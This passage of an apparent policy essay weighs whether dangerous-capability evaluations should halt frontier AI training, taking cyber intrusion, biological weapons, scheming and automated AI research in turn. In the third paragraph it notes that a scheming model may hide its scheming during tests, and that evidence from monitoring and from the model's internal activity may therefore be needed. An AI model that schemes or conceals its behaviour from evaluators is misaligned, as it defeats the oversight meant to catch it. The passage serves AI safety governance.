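The case for a short hold on training is strongest for cyber intrusion. Institutes already have cyber ranges, and a complete intrusion attempt takes hours or days, so a follow-up test would delay training only briefly. But a halt would achieve less here than for some other dangers, because models that can break into weakly defended networks already exist. Component results are now useful mainly as a warning of attacks on well-defended networks.

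A rule that required a complete demonstration would in practice never halt training over biological weapons, because a complete test could require making a dangerous weapon. Even a test with a harmless substitute takes months, and the 2025 laboratory trial was out of date before it finished. The body would therefore have to decide on partial evidence. Because the danger comes from people who use a model, restricting access to it would often address the risk more directly than stopping the training of its successor.

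Evaluators can test for scheming directly, so there is little reason to base a halt on its precursors. But a model that schemes may also hide it during the test. Finding no scheming should therefore count for less than a good result on a cyber range, and the developer could reasonably be required to supply evidence from monitoring and from the model's internal activity.

Automated AI research is the hardest case. Component tests have been a poor guide to it so far, but a halt on training could do more about this danger than about any of the others, because the danger is that each model speeds up the training of the next. Waiting for a demonstration of the whole task is also riskier here, because by the time a model can do all of a laboratory's research, the laboratory may have been using it for months. Inspectors could look for earlier signs in the laboratory's records, such as how many research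 decisions people still make and how quickly new methods are improving its models.
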